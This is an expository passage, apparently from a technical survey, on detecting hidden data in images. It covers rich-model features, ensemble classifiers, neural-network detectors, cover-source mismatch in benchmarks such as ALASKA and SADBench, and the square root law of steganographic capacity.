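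Longer groups of residuals would capture more of an image's structure, but the table grows too fast. Six residuals in a row would need 15,625 bins for each filter. A later variant avoids the tables by computing randomly weighted sums over larger neighbourhoods of residuals and recording how the sums are distributed. It needs 12,870 features.

Fridrich and Kodovský used training examples to choose which submodels to include in their model, whereas earlier designers had usually chosen features by hand for a particular embedder. They tested the model on HUGO, on an embedder that mainly changes pixels near edges, and on plain ±1 embedding. Accuracy levelled off as the model grew.

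### More features than images

With 34,671 features, the choice of classifier becomes difficult. The simplest candidate is the Fisher linear discriminant, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The weights are

$$w=(\Sigma_c+\Sigma_s)^{-1}(\mu_s-\mu_c)$$

where μ_c and μ_s are the average features of covers and stego objects, and the covariance matrices Σ_c and Σ_s describe how the features vary together within each class.

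The covariances matter because individual features are weak. Suppose two counts vary by hundreds between smooth and rough photographs, but nearly always rise and fall together. Embedding raises one by 20 and doesn't change the other. Neither count is useful by itself, but the difference between them may reveal the embedding clearly. The formula finds such differences automatically if the covariances are accurate.

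A covariance matrix for 34,671 features has about 1.2 billion entries. Training on half of the BOSSbase photographs provides 5,000 covers and 5,000 stego objects. Because there are fewer examples than features, the matrix has no inverse, and some weightings separate the training images perfectly by chance but do badly on new ones.

Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub solved this with an ensemble classifier, a group of simple classifiers that vote. Each member learns a Fisher discriminant on its own pseudo-random subset of the features (Chaumont and Kouider, 2012). A member with 1,000 features needs a matrix of only a million entries, which 10,000 examples are enough to estimate. The ensemble is also much faster to train, because the time to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of the number of features. Inverting a hundred of these smaller matrices takes about one four-hundredth of the time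 needed to invert the full one.

Each member of the ensemble is a poor detector, but if 101 members were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because members learn from the same collection of photographs and share some features, so some of their mistakes coincide. Each member trains on its own random sample of the images, and the designer can estimate its errors using the images it has not seen. The designer can then use these estimates to choose the size of the feature subsets and the number of members without a separate test set.

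The main alternative was the support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes but becomes slow with many features or examples. DDE Lab reports that ensembles perform about as well and take much less computation to train, so steganalysts can use richer models and more images. In 2015 Cogranne and co-workers found that a single linear classifier did as well as an ensemble's vote if its training included a suitable penalty against overfitting.

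### The contest to break HUGO

Ensembles and high-dimensional features proved effective in the BOSS contest of 2010 and 2011. The organisers published HUGO and a collection of photographs for training, then released 1,000 test images. Contestants had to identify which images carried a HUGO payload of 0.4 bits per pixel and which were untouched. They could generate as many training examples as they liked, while HUGO could no longer be changed in response to what they found.

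Fridrich, Kodovský, Holub and Goljan won by classifying 80.3% of the test images correctly. *Breaking HUGO* (2011) describes their work chronologically, and *Steganalysis of content-adaptive steganography in spatial domain* (2011) gives a technical account. When half the images carry a payload, that accuracy corresponds to an average error of about 20%. This was a clear defeat for an embedder meant to be highly undetectable, but a Warden with that error rate would still accuse many innocent senders.

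The winners looked at statistics that HUGO did not protect. HUGO measures the distortion from a change by how much it disturbs groups of three neighbouring pixel differences, which involve four pixels in a row. Its designers had taken this model from SPAM and enlarged it to more than ten million combinations. But four neighbouring second-order residuals depend on six pixels, so their co-occurrences include patterns that HUGO's distortion measure does not cover. The winning features combined such higher-order residuals with minimums and maximums, and led directly to the spatial rich model.

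HUGO's model also had a gap, because its published settings counted differences only up to 90 brightness levels. Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub showed later in 2011 that this cut-off left a detectable trace, and researchers who test HUGO now usually raise the limit to 255. HUGO protected more than ten million statistics but could still be detected, because the Warden could see which ones it protected and then choose others.

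Later detectors also took into account which pixels the embedder was likely to change. The embedder chooses pixels by texture, which embedding barely alters, so a Warden can estimate each pixel's probability of change from the stego object. *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images* (2014) builds these probabilities into the co-occurrence tables. The ordinary model adds 1 to a bin for every group of four residuals, but this version adds the highest change probability in the group. If the four probabilities are 0.02, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01, the bin gains 0.30. Groups in textured areas such as gravel therefore count much more than groups in smooth areas such as clear sky. Even imprecise estimates of the probabilities substantially improved detection of three embedders.

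*Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016) reports that an earlier method of using such knowledge reduced the error against WOW to 18% at 0.4 bits per pixel and 34% at 0.1. The later version did slightly better in Butora's tests.

### Networks that learn their own filters

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters. The rich model's steps fit this format well. *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) takes a reduced version with three residual values and 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 combinations, and rebuilds its filtering, rounding and counting as network layers. This network was built to detect forged images, but it also shows an advantage of using networks for steganalysis,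 which is that training can adjust every step the rich model's designers had to fix by hand.

The first successful networks reused much of the rich model's design. XuNet, which Xu, Wu and Shi published in 2016, begins with a single high-pass filter that stays fixed during training. Its next layer takes the absolute values of its filter outputs, which serves the same purpose as the rich model's merging of groups of opposite sign. It then applies a function that flattens out for large values, much like truncation. XuNet detected two modern embedders about as well as the rich model did.

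YeNet, by Ye, Ni and Yi (2017), starts with 30 filters from the rich model, which training then modifies. It cuts off large residuals at a fixed limit but doesn't round the rest, and it can also take a map of likely changes as input. It outperformed the rich model, including the version that uses change probabilities.

SRNet, which Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich published in 2019, drops most of the borrowed parts. Its filters start from random numbers, so the network has to learn to remove the picture during training. The design helps mainly by postponing pooling, the step in which a network shrinks its internal images by replacing each small block of values with their average or maximum. A network that recognises cats can pool early because a cat is still recognisable at half the resolution, but early pooling can erase the changes made by embedding.

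In the row of eight pixels, the cover's residuals at pixels 3, 4 and 5 are 1, −1 and 0, which average 0. The stego object's are 2, −3 and 1, which also average 0, so averaging at this point would remove the only evidence of embedding. If the network first discards the signs, the averages become 2/3 and 2, which still differ. SRNet therefore keeps the full resolution for its first seven layers, where it can turn faint residuals into values that don't cancel when averaged, and starts pooling only after that.

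In Butora's tests at 0.4 bits per pixel, the better of two neural networks made 40% to 50% fewer errors than the rich model, with an error rate of 9.0% for WOW. Its images were also smaller, which should make detection harder. However, the networks also trained on a second collection of photographs, so their design may not account for all of the improvement.

Networks have an advantage partly because they can use evidence from one small area. A co-occurrence table combines counts from the whole image, so a few unusual pixels have little effect among 260,000 groups. Yousfi, Butora and Fridrich found in 2021 that networks sometimes base a confident decision on a few local flaws, such as a changed JPEG coefficient that should have stayed zero, as it was in the cover.

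### Borrowing from image recognition

Networks are hard to train on faint signals. With small payloads, a network may never begin to learn, so researchers often train it on a large payload first and then on smaller ones. They can also start with a network already trained on a much larger collection of images. JIN-SRNet, for example, is a version of SRNet first trained to detect a JPEG embedder in pictures from ImageNet, a collection made for object recognition. Further training then adapts it to the embedder and images of interest.

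Ordinary image classifiers can also become good detectors, although their original task required them to ignore noise. In 2021, Yousfi, Butora and two co-workers adapted EfficientNet, a family of networks for object recognition. Unmodified, EfficientNet did worse than SRNet on the BOSSbase photographs and a similar collection. Like most image classifiers, it reduces the resolution in its first layer. When the researchers changed the early layers to preserve the resolution, it improved markedly and set new records for JPEG images.

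Nobody knows the true statistics of photographs, so it is hard to say how much better detectors could become. In 2023, Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich avoided this problem by using artificial images whose statistics they had specified, which let them calculate how well the best possible detector would perform. Noise reduced SRNet's performance only a little in smooth images, but in textured ones SRNet could fall well short of the best possible detector. Most of the shortfall disappeared when the network trained on many noisy versions of one fixed textured scene. SRNet could evidently learn the statistics of a single scene but had difficulty with the variety of scenes.

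Binghamton University's *Publications* lists a 2025 paper on using transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge images in groups rather than one at a time. Another 2025 paper on the list examines how outliers in a camera's noise affect steganalysis.

### What the Warden knows in these tests

In the usual laboratory test, the Warden knows almost everything except the key and the original cover. The researcher uses a known embedder to hide a payload of fixed size in each photograph in a collection, then trains the detector on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. The embedder, payload size and kind of photograph are therefore the same in training and testing. The ALASKA contests made the task more realistic by mixing image sources and embedding methods, but most of the error rates quoted here come from the simpler test.

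The Warden occasionally gets even more help from senders who reuse a key. In *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters*, the senders used the same key for every image. Reusing a key repeats the pseudo-random choices, so changes tend to recur at the same positions, which a network can learn. High accuracy under those conditions is weak evidence that the network would detect a sender who changes keys.

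A detector can also learn to separate the two sets of images by differences unrelated to embedding. DDE Lab warns about this for two versions of one of its feature extractors, which perform a step of JPEG compression slightly differently. If a researcher processed the covers with one version and the stego objects with the other, the error rate would be misleadingly low, because the detector would partly be recognising which version was used.

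The order of moves favours the Warden too. HUGO's designers fixed their algorithm first, and the contestants then spent months studying it. The same applies whenever a researcher trains a new detector on examples from a published embedder. The 20% error in the BOSS contest and the 9% for WOW were therefore achieved by defenders who moved second. A sender can also respond to a known detector. Yousfi's doctoral dissertation includes a method that uses feedback from state-of-the-art detectors to decide how to spread a payload over several covers.

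## What happens to a detector on unfamiliar images and methods

Most of the tests described so far used the same kind of photograph and the same embedder for both training and testing. A Warden can seldom arrange that in practice. Steganalysts call it cover-source mismatch when the innocent images a detector is used on differ from those in its training set, and stego-source mismatch when the embedder or the payload size differs. Either can ruin a fixed detector's accuracy, even if no opponent has studied the detector.

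### Why covers differ

*Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) attributes the differences between covers to the sensor, the camera's settings, the subject of the picture, later processing and compression. Processing matters because detectors analyse an image's noise. At the sensor, the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. Denoising software averages neighbouring pixels, which makes their noise positively correlated, and sharpening makes it negatively correlated. Embedding also changes these correlations, so a detector trained on only one style of processing can mistake another style for a payload, or miss a payload because of it.

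Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, measure the loss of accuracy on new images as regret, which is a detector's error on those images minus the error of a detector trained on images from the same source. They trained a detector on plain photographs and tested it on photographs that had passed through a small filter. Regret was 27 percentage points for a sharpening filter and 50 for a denoising filter, at which point the detector did no better than guessing.

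The mismatch can also arise in the Warden's own software. *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation* compares two versions of libjpeg, a common library for reading and writing JPEG files. The error was large when the Warden used one version to compute features in training and the other in testing, but barely measurable when only the images came from different versions.

Ker and Pevný (2014), in *A mishmash of methods for mitigating the model mismatch mess*, used photographs from Flickr users to study how a change in the source of the covers shifts the images' features. They kept the embedder and the detection method fixed, so that only the source varied. Two fairly simple remedies, centring the features and combining several classifiers, considerably reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the change but did not remove it.

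Centring means subtracting an average from each feature. Suppose a feature is about 100 in the training covers and 110 in the stego objects, and the detector flags anything above 105. A new camera adds 20 to everything, so the detector flags every picture from it. If half of the user's pictures carry a payload, their average is 125, and subtracting it puts covers at −5 and stego objects at +5, as in the training set. But if all of the user's pictures carry a payload, the average is 130 and every picture ends up at 0. The pictures of a user who hides nothing also end up at 0, so the detector can't distinguish the two users after centring.

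### The ALASKA contests

Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas (2019), in *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge*, describe a successor to the BOSS contest that was meant to resemble a forensic analyst's work. According to *Modern Steganalysis*, a set of slides on the contest, the images were colour JPEGs of various sizes, with quality settings from 60 to 100 and randomly chosen resizing, sharpening and denoising. The organisers used four embedding methods and adjusted the payload to each image's size.

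The organisers ranked contestants by the missed-detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, rather than by P<sub>E</sub>. Contestants sorted 5,000 test images from most to least suspicious, and the organisers computed the ROC curve from that order. This made the contest easier than real use in one respect, because nobody had to choose a threshold in advance for images of unknown origin.

The Binghamton University team that won the contest had beaten all earlier entries by more than 10% in missed detections, according to the contest's news page, ALASKA (2019). *Breaking ALASKA* describes how the team divided the problem into familiar cases. For each quality setting from 60 to 98, the team trained separate versions of SRNet that distinguished between the embedders, and it developed a different method for settings 99 and 100.

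Training a separate detector for each quality setting may be unnecessary. Yousfi (2022), in *Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis*, found that one network trained on a range of quality settings did about as well as networks each trained on a single setting. In the second contest, networks adapted from object recognition and trained on an even wider range of settings clearly outperformed SRNet.

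Yousfi also gives an example of how the usual scores can overstate a detector's performance. One detector has an area under the curve of 0.93, weighted towards low false-alarm rates, but it still misses 36% of stego objects at 5% false alarms. In the imaginary service with 10 million inputs, that setting would also produce 500,000 false alarms.

### SADBench

*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SADBench, a larger test of unfamiliar conditions. It tests eight detectors against twelve embedders on photographs from the second ALASKA contest and on DIV2K, a collection of high-quality pictures. Nearly all the embedders are neural networks. Seven, including DS, HiNet, PRIS, StegFormer, DeepMIH and CRoSS, hide a whole picture in another picture. The other five, including HiDDeN, FNNS, CLPSTNet and RoSteALS, hide text. The payloads are hateful memes and harmful instructions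 instead of random bits.

The main score is F1, which combines the two kinds of error:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of stego objects the detector flags, FP is the number of covers it flags, and FN is the number of stego objects it misses. Half of the test images are stego objects, so a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, one that flags a random half scores 0.5, and one that flags nothing scores 0.

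When training and testing matched, the two best detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, averaged above 0.96 for both kinds of payload and both image sets. A rich model with an ensemble classifier averaged between 0.58 and 0.80. The scores often collapsed when something changed:

| Change | Detector | F1 when matched | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALASKA to DIV2K, embedder DS | StegNet | 0.99 | 0.03 |
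| DIV2K to ALASKA, embedder HiNet | StegNet | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DIV2K to ALASKA, embedder CLPSTNet | SiaStegNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| DIV2K to ALASKA, embedder RoSteALS | StegNet | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Embedder StegFormer to DS | StegNet | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Embedder StegFormer to CRoSS | StegNet | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Embedder HiDDeN to FNNS | SiaStegNet | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Embedder CRoSS to HiNet | XuNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

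Three other networks did as badly as StegNet on DS, with scores falling from about 0.97 to 0.01 or 0.02 when the image set changed. But on PRIS and CRoSS, most networks stayed near 1 in both directions. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, had an average F1 between 0.10 and 0.30.

The strangest result is that StegNet reliably detected StegFormer's small changes but missed almost all of CRoSS's much larger ones. CRoSS generates a new picture instead of making small changes to an existing one, and on DIV2K its colour values differ from the cover's by 17.5 levels on average, compared with 1.5 for StegFormer. A faint signal therefore can't explain the misses. StegNet had evidently learned StegFormer's particular traces rather than any general sign of tampering.

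The results for a new image set need some caution because the embedder may have changed along with the covers. The embedders are networks too, so if each image set had its own copy of DS, the copy trained on DIV2K may have left different traces from the one trained on the ALASKA photographs.

### Misplaced thresholds and lost information

An F1 of 0.01 means that the detector caught at most about 1% of the stego objects, but its scores may still distinguish them from covers. Suppose a detector flags scores above 0.5, and on a new image set it gives every cover 0.1 and every stego object 0.3. Its F1 is 0, yet its area under the curve is 1, because a threshold of 0.2 would separate the images perfectly.

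Sun and colleagues publish areas under the curve only for matched tests, so we can't tell from their data which kind of failure occurred. The matched results do show that F1 can mislead. SRNet's F1 against DeepMIH on the ALASKA photographs is 0.45, far above the failing scores in the table, but its area under the curve is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

*Agility for Steganalysis* (Zorek, Pevný and Böhme, 2026) reports both measures under changed conditions, but for payloads in the comment and metadata sections of JPEG files rather than in the pixels. One detector missed every stego file, whether or not the compression library changed, although its area under the curve stayed between 0.66 and 0.70. A better threshold would have detected some of the files, but not many at a low false-alarm rate.

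Another detector failed in the opposite direction. It was trained on files that store the image in a single pass, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 24.5% on innocent files that store the image in several passes of increasing detail. Its area under the curve also fell from 0.96 to 0.84, so no new threshold could have fully restored its performance.

If only the threshold is wrong, the Warden can reset it using innocent images from the new source, without any stego objects. If the scores no longer separate innocent images from stego objects, the detector needs new training. A defender who set the threshold in advance and keeps it misses the stego objects in both cases.

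Zorek and colleagues also tested a network built to mirror the nested structure of a JPEG file. Its average accuracy on covers and stego files stayed between 98% and 99% when the file type, compression library or social media platform changed. Other detectors trained on the same files failed, so how a detector represents a file can matter as much as the variety of its training data. However, the stego files held up to 1,024 bytes of hidden data in places a parser can read directly, and none of the simulated senders tried to make the file structure look normal.

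### How large the payloads were

SADBench's high matched scores are weak evidence that a detector would catch the distortion-minimising embedders that keep to textured areas. A full-size colour picture is a payload of 24 bits per pixel, or 8 bits per colour value, which is 20 times the largest payload in Butora's tests. All twelve embedders in SADBench change the colour values by more than one level on average. An embedder that only adds or subtracts one level can't average more than one, and it normally leaves most pixels unchanged.

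The transfer results may not carry over to such embedders either. Two networks trained separately to hide pictures can leave quite different traces, while WOW, HILL and MiPOD all make the same small change in similar places. So a detector trained on one of these three methods is more likely to catch the others, though it starts with a much smaller margin for error.

Changing the cover images hurt the senders in SADBench much less than it hurt the detectors. DeepMIH recovered hidden pictures about as accurately on the unfamiliar image set as on the one it had trained on. CLPSTNet recovered 86% of text messages exactly when moved from one image set to the other, and 98% in the reverse direction. A sender's network only has to work with the receiver's, while the Warden's detector has to work against every sender's network.

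### Training on more sources and methods

The obvious remedy is to train on a wide mixture. Abecidan and colleagues compared this with more selective approaches on photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. They hid one bit per non-zero JPEG coefficient, a large payload, and detectors trained on the user's own photographs made errors of only 1% to 3%. The table gives the regret in percentage points for detectors trained on other images:

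| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs with the user's compression settings | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Nearest of the eight sources for the whole set | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Nearest of the eight sources for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Imitation of the user's processing | 8 | 7 | 26 |

The mixture was better than plain photographs for all three users, but it was still almost useless for the Canon. Choosing the nearest source for each image worked perfectly for the Nikon, presumably because one of the eight sources happened to resemble it.

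The last row is TADA, the researchers' method. It takes 500 unlabelled pictures from the user, some of which may carry payloads, and adjusts a filter until the noise in other photographs matches the noise in those pictures. The Warden then trains a detector on the filtered photographs. TADA gave the most consistent results, but it assumes that all 500 pictures were processed the same way and that the Warden knows the embedder. Its simple filter also can't reproduce the effects of resizing. Even in this favourable setting, the detector for the Canon was wrong about 27% of the time.

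Adding known embedders to a detector's training set takes little time. Detectors in SADBench took half an hour or less to train, whereas one embedder took 153 hours. The Warden has more difficulty with an embedder it has no examples of.

Sun and colleagues tested detectors singly and argue that combining them in an ensemble would widen coverage without solving the problem of unseen methods. An ensemble would also produce more false alarms. If a Warden runs twelve specialised detectors, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, and acts whenever any of them flags an image, about 11% of innocent images will trigger an alarm.

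### Learning from covers alone

A one-class detector is trained only on covers and flags any image that doesn't fit, so in principle it is universal, meaning that it works against any embedder. But photographs differ from each other far more than embedding changes any one of them. A cover from an unusual camera can lie further from the training covers than a stego object from a familiar camera does. A Warden who uses one-class detection therefore doesn't depend on known embedders, but is still fully exposed to cover-source mismatch.

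*Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this idea. Its detector is a network that hides one picture in another and can also run backwards. The network trains on ordinary pictures and makes its own stego objects during training. In reverse, it learns to extract the hidden picture from a stego object but to return a cover unchanged. The Warden runs the network backwards on each suspicious image and flags the image if the output differs too much from the input.

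Wang and colleagues trained their new detector on faces and tested it on three other image sets, against six published embedders that hide pictures. Six standard detectors, trained on faces and on stego objects from the new network, often scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The new detector was right at least 98% of the time on DIV2K, 81% to 91% on a second set and 77% to 87% on a third.

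The DIV2K result is probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the detector's threshold after seeing its scores on that set. On the second set, four of the seven accuracies lie between 90.0% and 90.3%. If half of the test images were covers, a detector would reach about this accuracy by catching nearly every stego object from those embedders and wrongly flagging about a fifth of the covers. The method also needs a hidden picture that a network can at least partly extract, so it offers little against a short encrypted message.

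### Declining to decide

A detector can also abstain when an image is too unfamiliar. Ker and Pevný already considered detectors that can return "don't know", and *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution to mismatch may be to recognise it and give no verdict.

*Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) proposes a way to check whether a detector is unreliable on a batch of images from one suspect. It uses two classifiers. The first learns to separate covers from stego objects, and the second learns from the same images with a further random message embedded in each. If the two often contradict each other on a new batch, the Warden has reason to distrust both. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since both can be wrong in consistent ways.

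Abstaining turns some errors into undecided cases that somebody still has to handle, and the number of these cases is likely to grow. Zorek and colleagues sampled 1,000 archived JPEG files for each year from 1995 to 2024 and found that the variety of file structures rose steadily. A detector that abstains on anything new would abstain more often each year until its owner retrained it.

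## How much can be hidden before detection becomes certain

Theorists ask how much a sender can hide from every possible detector, because an error rate measured with one detector doesn't show how well a better one would do. Unless the embedder imitates unaltered images exactly, the share of an image that can safely carry hidden data shrinks as the image grows.

### A bound on every detector

The cryptographer Christian Cachin treated covers and stego objects as two probability distributions. For each possible object x, P<sub>C</sub>(x) is the probability that the cover source produces x, and P<sub>S</sub>(x) is the probability that the embedder does. Cachin measured security by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

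$$D=\sum_x P_C(x)\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

An embedder is ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

A detector reduces each object to a yes or a no. Processing data can never increase the divergence between two distributions, so the detector's answers on covers and on stego objects can differ by no more than D. It flags covers with probability P<sub>FA</sub> and stego objects with probability 1 − P<sub>MD</sub>, which gives

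$$P_{FA}\ln\frac{P_{FA}}{1-P_{MD}}+(1-P_{FA})\ln\frac{1-P_{FA}}{P_{MD}}\le D$$

This holds for every detector, including those that nobody has invented yet. With no false alarms it reduces to P<sub>MD</sub> ≥ e<sup>−D</sup>. A looser version, which follows from Pinsker's inequality, is easier to use:

$$P_E\ge\frac12-\frac12\sqrt{\frac D2}$$

P<sub>E</sub> is at least 45% when the divergence is 0.02 and at least 25% when it is 0.5. A large divergence removes this lower limit, but the Warden still has to find a detector that exploits the divergence.

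Calculating D requires P<sub>C</sub>, but Ker argues that statistical models of real covers are very inaccurate. Proofs about D therefore apply to artificial, mathematically defined covers, and only experiments can show whether photographs behave the same way.

Divergence adds up over independent objects. If each photograph with a payload contributes 0.01, 100 contribute 1 and 1,000 contribute 10. Against a Warden who tolerates no false alarms, the sender's minimum chance of escaping detection falls from 99% for one photograph to 37% for 100 and 0.005% for 1,000. Moulin and co-workers calculated that if a sender keeps hiding the same number of bits per pixel, the missed-detection rate falls exponentially as the amount of data grows. Ker responded by asking why anyone would hide messages at a fixed rate if it leads to certain detection.

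### Perfect and imperfect embedders

The secure capacity is the largest payload that keeps the detector's error above a chosen level. A perfect embedder produces stego objects with exactly the same distribution as covers, so the divergence D between the two distributions stays at zero however much the sender transmits. Its secure capacity grows in proportion to the size of the cover, which means twice as many pixels can carry twice as many bits.

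A sender who knows the distribution of covers exactly can match it. A sender who doesn't know it but can draw as many covers as needed can use rejection sampling, a form of cover selection that Hopper, von Ahn and Langford use in *Provably Secure Steganography*. At one bit per photograph, the sender draws two photographs on average for each one sent. Each photograph carries very little, but capacity grows linearly with the number sent, so a thousand photographs carry a thousand bits.

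The guarantee of Hopper and colleagues is computational, meaning it holds against detectors with realistic computing power. They also prove that this kind of security requires the ability to sample from the cover source. Sampling can be hard because covers may depend on each other. For example, photographs from one holiday share a place and weather, so a sender who picks each one independently from a large archive would produce an odd sequence, even though every picture is genuine.

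An imperfect embedder leaves some statistical divergence between covers and stego objects. Filler classes all embedders built for real digital media as imperfect. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, argues that a perfect embedder for such complex covers will probably never exist, because neither the sender nor the Warden knows the cover source perfectly.

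### The square root law

Ker suggested in 2004 that capacity grows more slowly than cover size, conjectured a square root relationship in 2005, and first proved one in 2006. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) say the square root law already appears in a paper they published in 2005.

In the simplest version, a cover has n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. An unaltered pixel is 1 with probability p. A payload of size m occupies each pixel with probability m/n, and an occupied pixel is 1 with a different probability, q. Two things then hold as n grows:

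- If m/√n grows without limit, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists.
- If m/√n tends to zero, every detector approaches guessing.

Suppose a pixel is a one with probability p = 0.5 if it carries no payload and q = 0.75 if it does. With no payload, a cover of 1 million pixels has 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A payload of 2,000 pixels adds 2,000 × 0.25 = 500 ones on average, which is one standard deviation. In a cover of 100 million pixels, the standard deviation is 5,000, so a payload of 20,000 pixels also adds one standard deviation, which means the payload grows only tenfold when the cover grows 100-fold.

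The table compares a sender who always uses 0.2% of the pixels with one who uses a number of pixels proportional to the square root of the total. The P<sub>E</sub> values assume a Warden who counts the ones.

| Pixels | Payload at 0.2% | Shift in standard deviations | P<sub>E</sub> | Payload of 2√n | Shift in standard deviations | P<sub>E</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 48% | 200 | 1 | 31% |
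| 1 million | 2,000 | 1 | 31% | 2,000 | 1 | 31% |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 10 | 0.00003% | 20,000 | 1 | 31% |

To prove that large payloads are detectable, Ker only has to produce one good detector, and counting ones is enough. Assume that q is larger than p, and let the Warden flag an object when the count exceeds np by more than half the expected shift, m(q − p)/2. Either kind of error then requires the count to stray from its expected value by at least that amount. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this, so both error rates satisfy

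$$P_{FA},\,P_{MD}\le\exp\left(-\frac{m^2(q-p)^2}{2n}\right)$$

The right-hand side vanishes as m/√n grows. For a payload of 20,000 in a million pixels, it is about 4 in a million.

Proving that small payloads are safe requires an argument about all detectors, which Cachin's bound supplies. The payload raises the probability that a pixel is 1 from p to p + (m/n)(q − p). For a small change δ in this probability, the divergence per pixel is about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Adding up n pixels gives

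$$D\approx n\cdot\frac{\left(\frac mn(q-p)\right)^2}{2p(1-p)}=\frac{m^2}{n}\cdot\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

If m/√n tends to zero, so does D, and every detector's P<sub>E</sub> must approach 50%. For a payload of 2,000 in a million pixels, D is about 0.5, so no detector can have a P<sub>E</sub> below 25%. The counting detector's 31% is close to that limit.

If m/√n instead settles at a constant r, the divergence also settles at a constant. Ker calls r the root rate, and Filler uses it to define the capacity of imperfect embedders. In the example, r is 2 bits per square root of a pixel. A better embedder has a higher root rate, but the payload it can hide at a given risk still grows only as √n. If payload pixels were 1 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.75, the sender could hide five times as much at the same risk, which is 10,000 bits in a million pixels and 100,000 in 100 million. Filler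 looked for the highest root rate among embedders that change pixels independently by at most one level. The best solution differed from ordinary ±1 embedding only at the ends of the brightness range.

A sender who keeps using the same channel can safely hide fewer bits in each new image. At a root rate of 2, the first million pixels can hold 2,000 bits, the second million adds only 828, and the hundredth million adds about 100.

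### What the proofs assume

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to covers that form a Markov chain, in which each pixel's probabilities depend on the pixel before it. Their proof assumes that the embedding changes are independent of each other and that the stego objects differ in distribution from the covers. According to Vlasov's *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019), the law also holds for Markov random fields, where a pixel can depend on neighbours on all sides.

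The simple proof also leaves out the length of the key. A key that can select any path through m of the n pixels needs nearly m log<sub>2</sub> n bits. For a payload of 2,000 bits in a million pixels, the key needs almost 40,000 bits, about twenty times as many as the message.

If the key is short, a Warden with unlimited computing power can try every path. On the right path in the example, about three quarters of the 2,000 pixels are 1. The chance that 2,000 cover pixels are so unbalanced is below 2<sup>−377</sup>, so even the 2<sup>128</sup> paths of a 128-bit key would almost certainly produce no false match. Ker proved in 2009 that, for this kind of embedding, the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload for the square root law to hold. He qualified this condition a year later in *The Square Root Law does not require a linear key*. No real Warden can try 2<sup>128</sup> keys,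 so the result limits what theory can guarantee but does not provide a practical way to catch senders.

Distortion-minimising embedders need another extension because they change some pixels much more often than others. Ker's 2017 extension expresses each pixel's cost as Fisher information and excludes "free bits", meaning a substantial supply of pixels whose costs shrink towards zero. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* (2019) reports that this result is not tight enough to guide a sender at realistic image sizes. The predicted kind of scaling did appear in real images, provided the cropping kept the same mix of pixel costs at every size.

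Korzhik and colleagues consider a Warden who may even know the original cover but sees the stego object only through a noisy channel. In this setting, the noise hides small changes, but the amount the sender can hide still follows a square root law.

### Tests on photographs

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich, 2008) tests the law on real images with three embedders and four detectors, and reports close agreement for both ordinary pixel images and JPEGs. For nsF5, an improved version of the JPEG embedder F5, Filler plots the largest payload that keeps P<sub>E</sub> constant against the number of non-zero coefficients. The fitted exponents are 0.53 and 0.54, where 0.5 would be an exact square root and 1 would be linear growth. At 0.53, an image with 100 times as many non-zero coefficients can hold about 11.5 times the payload, compared with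 10 times under the law.

Vlasov repeated the JPEG experiments with two newer tools, J-UNIWARD (the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD) and a linear classifier with 22,510 features. One set of images came from a single Flickr user's camera and the other from BOSSbase. Vlasov cropped each picture to several sizes and increased the payload according to four rules.

Detection became less accurate as the images grew if the payload stayed fixed, and more accurate if the payload was proportional to the number of pixels, N. Accuracy stayed roughly constant when the payload was proportional to √N. For the Flickr images, that meant about 11,000 bits in the smallest crops and 105,000 in the largest, which had 92 times as many pixels. Vlasov treated the smallest crops, where the payload equalled 14% of the number of pixels, as an outlier.

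The fourth rule, √N log N, kept accuracy slightly more constant than √N did. Coding can explain the extra log N factor, because the Warden sees changes to the image, not message bits. With a Hamming code, one change among 1,000 pixels conveys about 10 bits, and one among 10,000 conveys about 13. If the safe number of changes grows with the square root of the image size, changes are sparser in larger images, so each one conveys more bits.

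Vlasov's evidence for the extra factor is fairly weak. The difference between the two rules was small, and Vlasov split the images into training and test sets only once for each combination. Central crops may also differ in content from full photographs. The results differ much more clearly from linear growth.

### Spreading a payload over many images

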